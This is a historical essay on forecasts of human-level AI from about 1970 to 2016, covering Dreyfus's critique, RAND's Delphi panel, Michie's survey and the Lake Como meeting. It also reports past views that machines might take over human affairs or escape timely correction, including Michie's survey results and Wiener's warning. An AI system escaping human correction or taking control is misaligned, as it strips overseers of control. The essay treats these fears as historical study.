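The most extreme forecast of the period appeared in *Life* magazine on November 20, 1970, in Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person". Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have "incalculable" powers. This is the intelligence explosion Good described, with human-level intelligence arriving between 1973 and 1978. Other, unnamed researchers thought Minsky a little optimistic and commonly said it would take 15 years.

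Two histories that Muehlhauser quotes, one of them McCorduck's, report that Minsky objected to the quotation at the time and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

The rest of the article gives good reason to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of its subject, a robot called Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months and lay planks across crevices, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. These errors show only that he was careless and excitable, but Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with him for the article, accused him of something more serious. Raphael said Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers throughout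 his visit and never demonstrated anything for him. If Raphael was right, Darrach invented that scene and could have invented a quotation too.

The quotation also fits badly with what Minsky had published. In 1967 he had given a timescale of a generation, and it is hard to see why he would have shortened it to as little as three years by 1970.

Minsky's own memory isn't entirely reliable either. In the 1997 interview he said that he had believed in McCarthy's "realism", the view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years of hard work. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky using that line before 1981, and Minsky was less cautious in 1967, when he described himself as "convinced". His record should therefore include the 1967 forecast but not the *Life* quotation. It should also leave out the 15-year figure, because Darrach is the only source for it.

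### The doubters

Few people in the 1960s published a date for human-level machines, and some who knew computers well thought the optimists were wrong or at least premature. One such argument survives from a 1961 lecture series. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, admitted that he was no expert on computers, then described what existing programs could not do. McCarthy answered that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was "static", meaning that Pierce was judging computers by what they already did.

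McCarthy was right logically, since the limits of one year's programs are weak evidence about the next decade's programs. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points one by one.

Minsky then offered some bets. He thought that an IBM 704, already several years old, could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly, and could eventually read handwriting faster too. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a man "in fairly broad areas". A smartphone of 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Minsky's bets reflected the Dartmouth belief that programs were the obstacle and existing machines were nearly good enough. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The bets had no deadline, so Minsky could not lose them. Pierce named no date either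 and said he found the future "more difficult to talk about".

Shannon's doubts are more interesting because he had signed the Dartmouth proposal. He told the same gathering about a friend's chart that arranged computer scientists by their view of computers, from glorified slide rules on the right to machines already close to thinking on the left. The friend had put Shannon "a little left of center".

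Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. But he noted that one machine usually runs very slowly when it imitates another, and that the programmer has to describe exactly what the computer should imitate, which nobody could do for the brain. He added that computers and brains are built very differently. One wrong connection usually makes a computer malfunction, while the brain has wiring that looks partly random and keeps working when many of its parts fail. A computer also does one small operation at a time, while much of the nervous system is active at once.

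He concluded that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might take "a different type of computer than any we have today". No single component of this computer would have a simple job, and groups of components would share each function. He feared that it would be very hard for people to invent. In 1955 he had endorsed the view that the main thing missing was programs, but in 1961 he thought that a suitable machine might also be lacking.

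In 1963 Shannon compared AI research to prospecting for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs in the next ten or twenty years. Simulated networks of neurons had at most a few thousand neurons, so he did not expect spectacular results from them that soon without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought first-rate translation would need a machine with at least some primitive notion of what the words meant. His warning that prophets are usually too conservative applies to his own caution too. He said they extend past trends, and so predict faster trains where they should have predicted aeroplanes.

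The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider doubted the predicted dates but did not oppose the goal. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) he proposed a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That would leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". His proposal did not depend on the date, because the partnership would be useful for however long thinking machines took to arrive.

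### A panel's date for a machine with an IQ above 150

These were all individual opinions. In 1963 RAND tried asking a group. According to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), an earlier, little-known RAND project had combined the tips of horse-racing experts, whose forecasts were easy to check within a day. For longer forecasts, RAND's researchers wanted expert opinion without the drawbacks of a meeting, where the loudest person may prevail and people dislike backing down in front of their peers. They called their method Delphi, after the Greek oracle. Experts must stay anonymous and see a summary of the group's answers before answering again.

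Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, ran the first published Delphi study. They approached about 150 people and heard from 82, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to war, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For most technologies the procedure went like this:

1. The panel suggested developments that might happen within 50 years.
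2. Each member spread 100% of probability for each development over a series of periods, and the researchers worked out the year by which that member thought it had an even chance of happening.
3. The researchers reported the group's range and asked people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
4. They sent those reasons round and asked everyone to think again.

The published results included the median year and the two quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. The automation panel's median for automatic decisions at management level, in industrial and national planning, was 1979. Its median for a link between brain and computer that would extend human intelligence was 2010, with an upper quartile of 2600.

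The panel also estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. "Understand" meant only that it could answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median estimate was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The items are listed by median date, and robots for collecting refuse and doing housework come before this one, so the panel expected those robots at least as early.

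The item originally asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. That is close to what Turing and Good were writing about, but Gordon and Helmer replaced it with the IQ test because the wording was ambiguous. The quartiles were 40 years apart in the next round and 16 years apart in the last. The researchers had also added the definition of understanding between those two rounds, so the experts may have converged because they persuaded each other or because the question was clearer. Either way, their agreement doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. Across all the panels, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time until the median predicted date. By that rule, a median of 1990 should have had quartiles of about 1981 and 2007, so the panel agreed unusually closely, even though nobody had begun to build such a machine.

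Gordon and Helmer acknowledged the faults of their study. Some respondents dropped out and others replaced them. Perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous, and many respondents were answering outside their own fields.

Later grading of the panel's forecasts has been casual. Gordon calls his own look back "cursory". He counts automated translation and central data banks among the hits, and fusion power and a manned landing on Mars among the misses. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits the study with predicting translation software, grammar assistants and robots that have eliminated some jobs. Both checked whether the predicted technology existed when they were writing, without comparing its arrival with the panel's date. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts predicted that translating machines would be helping world communication by 1984. If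 the date is ignored, a forecast of a new machine can only look better as time passes. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a stricter check of another Delphi forecast, from 1969. Researchers took the predictions back to the people who had made them, and found that the forecasts were over-optimistic and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned.

Neither Gordon nor Bauman graded the forecast of a machine with a high IQ. That is a pity, because the forecast has a stated test and its date passed long ago, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses.

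### Dates without much about control

Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. The panel rated new kinds of employment and retraining as the best remedies, and thought a law to protect household and service jobs from machines would be useless and undesirable. Gordon and Helmer themselves listed war, the unfair distribution of resources, mass unemployment and the misuse of genetics as dangers. They did not list machines escaping control, although the panel had just given even odds of a machine with a genius's IQ by 1990. They were surprised that some respondents imagined computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves.

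The founders also rarely both predicted dates and discussed control. Turing and Good were exceptions who gave dates and wrote about machines taking control. Wiener wrote about control at length but declined even to say when a machine would play master-level chess. Simon and Minsky gave dates but, in the passages that made those dates famous, did not discuss how to keep such machines under control.

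In 1963 Shannon asked what people would do if machines became smarter than they are and started to take over. He answered that, judging from "the I.Q. level of machines now in existence", this was a long way off, if it happened at all. That was a reasonable answer given his expectations, but Simon could not have given it, because he thought machines would be able to do any work by 1980. Simon expected people to become "somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that performs the work", which assumes they would understand the system well enough to maintain it.

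## The first critics, the first survey and the postponement of safety, 1965 to 1984

In November 1957, Herbert Simon made his four predictions, which he expected to come true within ten years. In December 1965, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, assessed progress towards them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, and according to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert through him to evaluate its new research on artificial intelligence, led by Simon and Allen Newell. The paper compared the field to alchemy and argued that much of what researchers hoped for would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

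### Promises and results

Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success, optimism and then unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving and translation. In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. He wrote that nine years later the only improvement seemed to be that a machine could play poorly on a full-sized board. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

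Simon's "important new theorem" was no closer. Dreyfus found that a geometry program's proof about isosceles triangles had already been published by Pappus of Alexandria in about AD 300. W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, had praised the program for finding a proof that he thought the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years.

Some of the forecasts Dreyfus quoted had already failed. The researcher who wrote the geometry program had written in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Another researcher had promised in August 1957 that a device able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. Dreyfus deliberately picked failures, so his examples show that some experts were badly overconfident but not how many.

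The researchers could reply that they were moving along a continuum and had further to go. One anthology defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Alchemists also had an early success when they distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and it kept them trying to make gold for centuries. An early success is evidence of more to come only if the remaining problems are of the same kind as the solved ones, and Dreyfus thought they were not.

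### What the programs lacked

He named three human abilities that he thought the programs were missing.

*Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things a person is not attending to, like the ticking of a clot that you notice only when it stops. Dreyfus took an example from Simon's records of people thinking aloud over a chessboard. One player begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so this player can hardly have checked every piece and all its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's eye to the undefended rook. The programs only worked through moves, which Dreyfus called counting out.

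Dreyfus next argued that programs could not tell the essential from the accidental. To make a logic program plan ahead, Newell, Shaw and Simon had divided its twelve rules into eight that make large changes to a formula and four that make small ones. The program could then sketch a solution with the eight and fill in the details later. Dreyfus pointed out that dividing the rules was the step that took insight, and that people had done it before the programming began. This is perhaps his best argument, because anyone could check it against the published description of the program.

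The last was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and people understand it without ever settling the exact distance. Dreyfus borrowed his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher who had lost faith in automatic translation. It describes Little John finding his toy box and ends with the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen because they know the sizes of toy boxes and writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and that giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was a fantasy, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

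Dreyfus used the three abilities to sort intelligent activities by how far he thought digital computers could get with them:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association, where meaning is irrelevant | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses; checkers; proofs in elementary logic | Good |
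| Complex formal problems | Chess; Go; harder mathematics | Slight |
| Informal activities | Ordinary language; riddles; recognising distorted patterns | None |

He recommended that people and computers work together in the short run. He thought a chess player who picked out the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent.

### Where Dreyfus overstated

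Dreyfus saw the obvious objection to his argument. The brain obeys physics, a digital computer can in principle solve the equations of physics, and so a digital computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. He accepted this, but answered that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. This is a fair answer to people who wanted to copy the brain atom by atom, but it leaves open whether a computer might get the same results another way. Dreyfus admitted that there was "no way to fix a limit" to how closely clever programming might approximate those results. His claim that the boundary was near therefore depended heavily on the recent slowdown, which a temporary shortage of ideas or computing power would also have produced.

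Dreyfus's argument from the infinity of facts has a different fault. He wrote that a man betting on a horse may need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine cannot check every such possibility, and if it ignores some, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, replied that another human will sometimes do worse too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry MIT memo, Papert (1968) said that Dreyfus was asking machines for superhuman intelligence and then faulting the researchers for not having produced the ordinary kind.

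Papert is the clearest example of the critics who thought Dreyfus was misinformed. "His facts are almost always wrong," Papert wrote, and he particularly enjoyed proving Dreyfus wrong about chess. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play one by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. When a newsletter printed the game beside Dreyfus's sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That was literally true, but he had also used their weakness as evidence that programs were near their limit, and within about two years a program had passed the limit he seemed to have set.

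Papert also found a technical error in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus distinguished checkers from chess partly because he believed that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. Papert took seven as a plausible average number of legal moves per turn in checkers. That gives 7²⁰ sequences of twenty moves, or about 80 million billion, and a machine examining a million a second would need some 2,500 years. Samuel's program played checkers well without anything like a complete search, so its success did not show that checkers was a different kind of problem from chess.

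Papert's most important criticism was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from what he had read about the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert also denied that there was any stagnation. He argued that outsiders mistake the technical work of a mature field for a lack of progress, as if aviation had stalled because engineers no longer built whole aeroplanes by themselves. This argument was weaker, because aeroplanes already flew and nobody had a machine that could translate.

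Nearly fifty years later, Muehlhauser found historians still divided over Dreyfus. He expected to side with those who dismissed Dreyfus, because a Heidegger specialist's critique of computer science did not sound promising. But after reading the 1965 text, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also thought that researchers had barely answered Dreyfus, and had often misrepresented him when they did. Muehlhauser did not explain his reasons in detail, and he acknowledged that hindsight made the arguments easier to admire.

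He defended Dreyfus's sweeping statements about "digital computers" by taking them to mean digital computers programmed with the techniques of the day. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition", and he expected the missing abilities to require machines that were not digital. Digital computers have since beaten the world chess champion, and they can now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. Still, the programs that handle it learned from enormous amounts of text instead of following handwritten rules, and Dreyfus had said that the only way to make a computer understand language was "to program it to learn about the world". Dreyfus was right about what the programs of 1965 lacked, but he was wrong to think that no program for a digital computer could supply it.

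### Two official verdicts

Governments had funded some of the promised work, and they soon judged the results for themselves. Five American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. In 1966 an advisory committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Donald Michie, who directed Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence, offered an explanation from within the field in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He called language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" and blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had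 already said nearly the same thing.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. He submitted his report in 1972, urging the council to move money from "building robots" to biomedical and industrial uses. The council published it the next year with replies from other scientists, including Michie, whose work Lighthill had criticized especially harshly (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). The British government then ended its support for such research in all but two universities, according to one history that Muehlhauser cites.

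Both verdicts assessed what the funding had produced so far, and they are hard to fault on that. They could not show what later methods might do. Some historians date the first slump in artificial intelligence from these years, but the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in his own history of the field, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" because government and industry kept paying for promising applications.

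### Sixty-seven computer scientists

The famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s came from people who wanted to publish one. In 1972 Michie asked a larger group. He gave a questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists working in machine intelligence or close to it, and asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's figures, which add up to 101 because of rounding, they answered as follows:

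- 27% expected such systems within 20 years.
- 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% expected them to take more than 50 years.

No earlier survey of experts on this question is known, and the next one that Muehlhauser found dates from 2005.

Accounts of the survey differ on some details. *Michie Survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reports that almost everyone expected to wait more than 20 years, which cannot be right if 27% said 20 or less. Most of that 27% probably chose exactly 20, since there seem to have been only five options, running from five years to more than fifty. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents instead of 67, perhaps because a few people skipped the question.

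Katja Grace's main point is that the respondents were not especially optimistic. She puts their median answer at fifty years, while most later surveys had medians of thirty to forty. With so few options, someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The survey also covered more than five times as many people as all the other pre-1980 forecasts she knew of, so she argues that if it disagrees with the famous quotations, the quotations are the outliers.

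Nearly three-quarters of the respondents to Michie's survey thought that human-level machines were more than 20 years away, which is a good reason not to treat Simon and Minsky as spokesmen for their whole profession. But the survey came twelve years after Simon's forecast that machines would do any work a man can do, and after the failure of machine translation and of his prediction about chess. It shows what computer scientists believed after those disappointments, and many of them may have been more hopeful in 1960. Michie also included people who only worked near the field, and little is known about how he chose them.

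More than a quarter of the group were still optimistic enough to expect human-level machines by 1992, and they were wrong. The fifty-year answers pointed to 2022, so in 2015 Grace could still write that almost three-quarters of the forecasts had not yet been proved wrong.

### What they thought about takeover

Michie also asked about dangers. Most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, and few thought it would cause that life to atrophy. When asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

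Nearly half of the computer scientists who answered saw a substantial risk, or worse, that the kind of machine they were working on or near would eventually take over. Turing and Good had not been as isolated as they might seem. The result is rough because nobody defined "substantial", so one person may have meant one chance in twenty and another one in two. The word "ultimate" also allowed for a takeover centuries away. Michie did not report how many people skipped the question, or whether those who expected intelligent machines soon were also the most worried.

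### Ten men at Lake Como

Michie had tried out the same questionnaire in June 1972 at a villa on Lake Como in Italy, where ten men spent five days discussing the social implications of machine intelligence. He gave each of them two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. John McCarthy attended, though he said it was too soon to speculate. Powell corrects a well-known history in which he refused to attend for that reason.

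Nine of the ten were computer researchers from universities and companies. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland who came as a layman. The villa's director later wrote that the group had badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's reading list included Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine but not Wiener's 1960 article. It also included a pessimistic paper by Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA.

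The group nevertheless came up with a remarkable list of risks:

- People might lose freedom as machines took over their decisions.
- They might lose control of complex systems because they could not understand them.
- Automatic networks running cities might disregard human values.
- "Political megalomaniacs" might use intelligent machines.
- Democracies might turn tyrannical with better means of detecting, persuading and coercing people.
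- Countries might enter "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

They also discussed remedies, such as state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs, but they did not commit themselves to anything. In the conclusion they all signed, they wrote that increasingly important social consequences could now be seen, but that it would be some time before the technology was "developed to any significant degree".

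Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and gives two motives for it, one of which was money. Michie knew that Lighthill's report was coming and would probably hurt him. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should "either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". In April 1971 he had described the planned conference, then titled "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", entirely in terms of threats. By the time it met, the title no longer included the word "responsibility", and the conference report balanced risks against benefits such as better education and help for artists.

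The other motive was faith in the technology. McCarthy wrote in his planned speech that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". If he was right, it makes sense to build the machine first and ask it about policy later. But people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its answers, as with Good's docile machine.

The evidence about money is circumstantial. Powell says only that Lighthill's report may have influenced Michie, and that historians need to do more work on the individual participants. Michie is also an awkward example of someone putting the subject off, since he was the one who kept trying to return to it. "Disingenuous" seems unfair to McCarthy, who apparently believed what he said. Powell points out that the group contradicted itself by speculating for five days and then pleading that it was too early to speculate, though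 a person can consistently name a danger without yet knowing what to do about it.

### Was waiting reasonable?

There is a decent case that postponing work on safety was reasonable. In 1973 Michie's laboratory had programs that could pack simple objects on a surface and stack rings on pegs. Nobody knew how a human-level machine would work, and anyone who guessed would probably have guessed wrong. As Powell notes, researchers later largely abandoned the methods of 1972 in favour of neural networks, and harms on the Como list came about through techniques the group had not considered. Safety rules written for the programs of 1972 might have been useless for these later techniques. Most of the people in Michie's survey also thought human-level machines were decades away.

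This covers only part of the list, though. A government can use computers to watch and coerce people even if no machine is as clever as an adult. A program can also be impossible to understand without being intelligent, and Weizenbaum was already worried about such programs. Work on those problems could have started at once. In November 1972, only five months after the meeting, Michie himself recommended procedures for auditing computer programs.

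The group decided to wait but gave no way of telling when to stop, and people could argue indefinitely about what "any significant degree" meant. A modest test would have been enough. For instance, the group could have agreed to meet again once a program could translate a newspaper or beat a chess master.

Later events suggest that this mattered. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for it. He tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of money and participants. By then he was looking for help from historians and Labour politicians, because he could not keep his own colleagues interested.

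Meanwhile Weizenbaum attacked the field from within. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he condemned what he called the "artificial intelligentsia" for failing to question its effect on humanity. Michie was among the book's hostile reviewers. He thought reason and technology were, on balance, forces for good, and accused Weizenbaum of demagogy.

### Samuel marks Wiener's predictions

Arthur Samuel had told readers of *Science* in 1960 that Wiener's fears were mistaken. In March 1981 he had a chance to revisit that judgment, because P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, had asked him to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very hard to write a satisfactory review.

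Samuel thought Wiener had been too hasty about factories. Like most people in the early 1950s, Wiener had not appreciated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, or how much even the most menial factory job depends on sight. The fully automatic factory still had not arrived nearly thirty years later, but Samuel thought that it was coming and that Wiener had judged its social effects correctly.

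Samuel thought Wiener had been too cautious about information processing. Wiener had denied that machines would soon turn speech into writing, translate languages, or replace file clerks and librarians without human help. He believed that a computer's parts were far too bulky compared with the brain's. By 1981 engineers could expect to put a million circuit elements on a chip a centimetre square, and storing and processing information had become the computer's main use.

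Samuel was right about the chips and the growth of data processing, but he gave Wiener too little credit for his other forecast. Wiener had said he saw no sign that machines would soon translate or transcribe unaided, and that had held up for nearly thirty years. In 1981 people still did most translation and transcription, and Samuel admitted that a very large amount of work remained.

Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation in later life, and called it an irony of fate that Wiener did not live to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". As evidence, he cited the computer's very large contribution to human progress.

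That doesn't answer Wiener's 1960 warning, which was about machines that people cannot correct in time if they have given them the wrong purpose. To show that Wiener was mistaken, Samuel needed examples of such machines running for years without harm, but his examples were useful machines that people could correct or switch off. Wiener's warning was still mostly untested in 1981, and Samuel, his chief opponent in 1960, was not a neutral judge.

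Samuel also quoted with approval a remark from Wiener's paper that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who asked for the wrong thing and got it, is a good example of this.

### Fear of a winter

While Samuel was writing, companies were growing excited about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The first commercially successful expert system configured orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. Muehlhauser thinks this enthusiasm was mostly about profitable, specialised software, and that few people in the early 1980s were promising human-level machines.

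The older researchers recognised the mood and disliked it. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money had been hard to get, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared that it was about to disappoint people again. Drew McDermott, moderating a panel in 1984, described "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He wanted to prevent an "AI Winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

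Like Wiener's, this warning had a condition, a harm and a remedy, but the harm was to the field itself. McDermott evidently feared that customers and governments would lose faith and stop paying, as they had after the translation report and the Lighthill report. The boom continued for the time being, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

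## The databases of old predictions and the mistakes found in them, 2012 to 2016

After about 1973 few AI researchers published dates for human-level machines. The largest collection of such forecasts has only three from the years 1971 to 1992, according to Muehlhauser: two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and worked out when computers would match it. Dates became much more common from the 1990s. The Singularity Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid for the collection so that people could study them. (It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

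Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published the first study based on the database, *How We're Predicting AI*, in 2012. They concluded that AI experts' forecasts looked just like those of amateurs, and that both looked just like old forecasts that had failed. By 2016 other researchers had found that the comparison with amateurs rested on a misread spreadsheet, and that the comparison with failed forecasts had a statistical flaw.

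### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the institute and found 257 predictions made since 1950. They included a wide range of claims, even philosophical arguments that a computer can't think because it has no body. Only 95 of the predictions gave some kind of date for human-level AI, by which Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance".

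Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using these rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the entry came from a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. There were about as many of one as of the other, and not many of either.

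Under the first rule, Good's 1959 range of 1972 to 1989 would become 1980, only a year later than the middle date Good himself gave. Phrases like "within thirty years" are harder to convert because they may describe a range or an end date. If the forecast was made in 2000, the phrase would become 2015 when read as a range and 2030 when read as an end date. Armstrong decided each case by reading extracts from the sources.

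Armstrong also published the spreadsheet. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he encouraged readers to make their own estimates from a copy that left out his, and to choose their rules before they started. He added that the list included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert's forecast and no longer stood by.

### Why experts might be bad at this

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts even before they looked at the dates. Psychologists had found that how well experts perform depends mostly on the nature of the task. Experts tend to do well on repetitive, fairly predictable problems that they can break into parts, and above all on problems where they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 has to wait up to 31 years for the result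 of a single forecast. The only clear point Armstrong and Sotala found in the forecasters' favour was that everyone expects errors in this kind of work.

A forecaster can make the task easier by dividing up the problem, building a model and testing it on shorter-term predictions. Surprisingly many forecasters had not done this. Armstrong and Sotala cited Good's 1962 forecast and Armstrong's own as examples of forecasts based simply on the forecaster's feelings.

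Experts' poor record in some other subjects is only an indirect reason to doubt their predictions about AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that experts predict some things well. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, and chemists can predict how a reaction will turn out. Somebody would have to show how closely AI resembles the subjects where experts do badly, and how badly they do there. AI Impacts had not investigated either question.

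Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by insight. Grind means applying hard work and money to a problem that people already know how to attack. Armstrong and Sotala thought people predict this kind of progress quite well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but the announced dates are seldom ridiculous. They gave Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, as the extreme case, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a regular curve.

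Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture published in 1859, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will settle such a problem. Human-level AI was even harder to predict, because nobody knew which ideas were missing, whereas Riemann had stated what needed proving.

Many forecasters in the collection argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain on some measure, such as operations per second. This assumes that steady work is enough and no new insight is needed, which the forecasters often failed to argue for. Armstrong and Sotala thought that people who proposed to scan a human brain and simulate it had defended this assumption unusually well. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had believed that the main thing missing was programs, not faster machines. If they were right, AI depended on new insights,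 which helps explain why the founders' predicted dates were so poor.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI forecasts. One is that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to interest people but late enough that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check. The other is the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007. It holds that people predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them.

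They found some support for the twenty-year theory. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for that range. It is even weaker evidence of bad faith, since forecasts have to cluster somewhere, and many people may honestly have believed that AI was about twenty years off.

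To test the Maes-Garreau law, Sotala estimated when each forecaster would die. He assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older, as he explained in the comments under *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's blog post on the early results. A forecast fit the law if it fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so someone aged 60 in 2000 would fit it with any date from 2015 to 2025. Only 12 of 55 forecasts (22%) fit. An earlier count, with only one forecast per person, had found 6 of 37.

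It is hard to say whether 22% is low without knowing how many forecasts would land in that window by chance. A better test is the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive around the time they expected to die, older forecasters would predict shorter waits. In a revised version of the collection, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation is −0.017, which is close to zero, so the law seems to be false, at least for AI.

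The most damaging result was how much the forecasters disagreed, often by fifty years. If one person predicts 2020 and another predicts 2070, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more, whenever the machine arrives. But AI Impacts noted that the whole spread of forecasts may still be informative even when most individual forecasts are far off.

### The misread column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered the spreadsheet error and described it in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published on May 17, 2016. The main clue was that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts.

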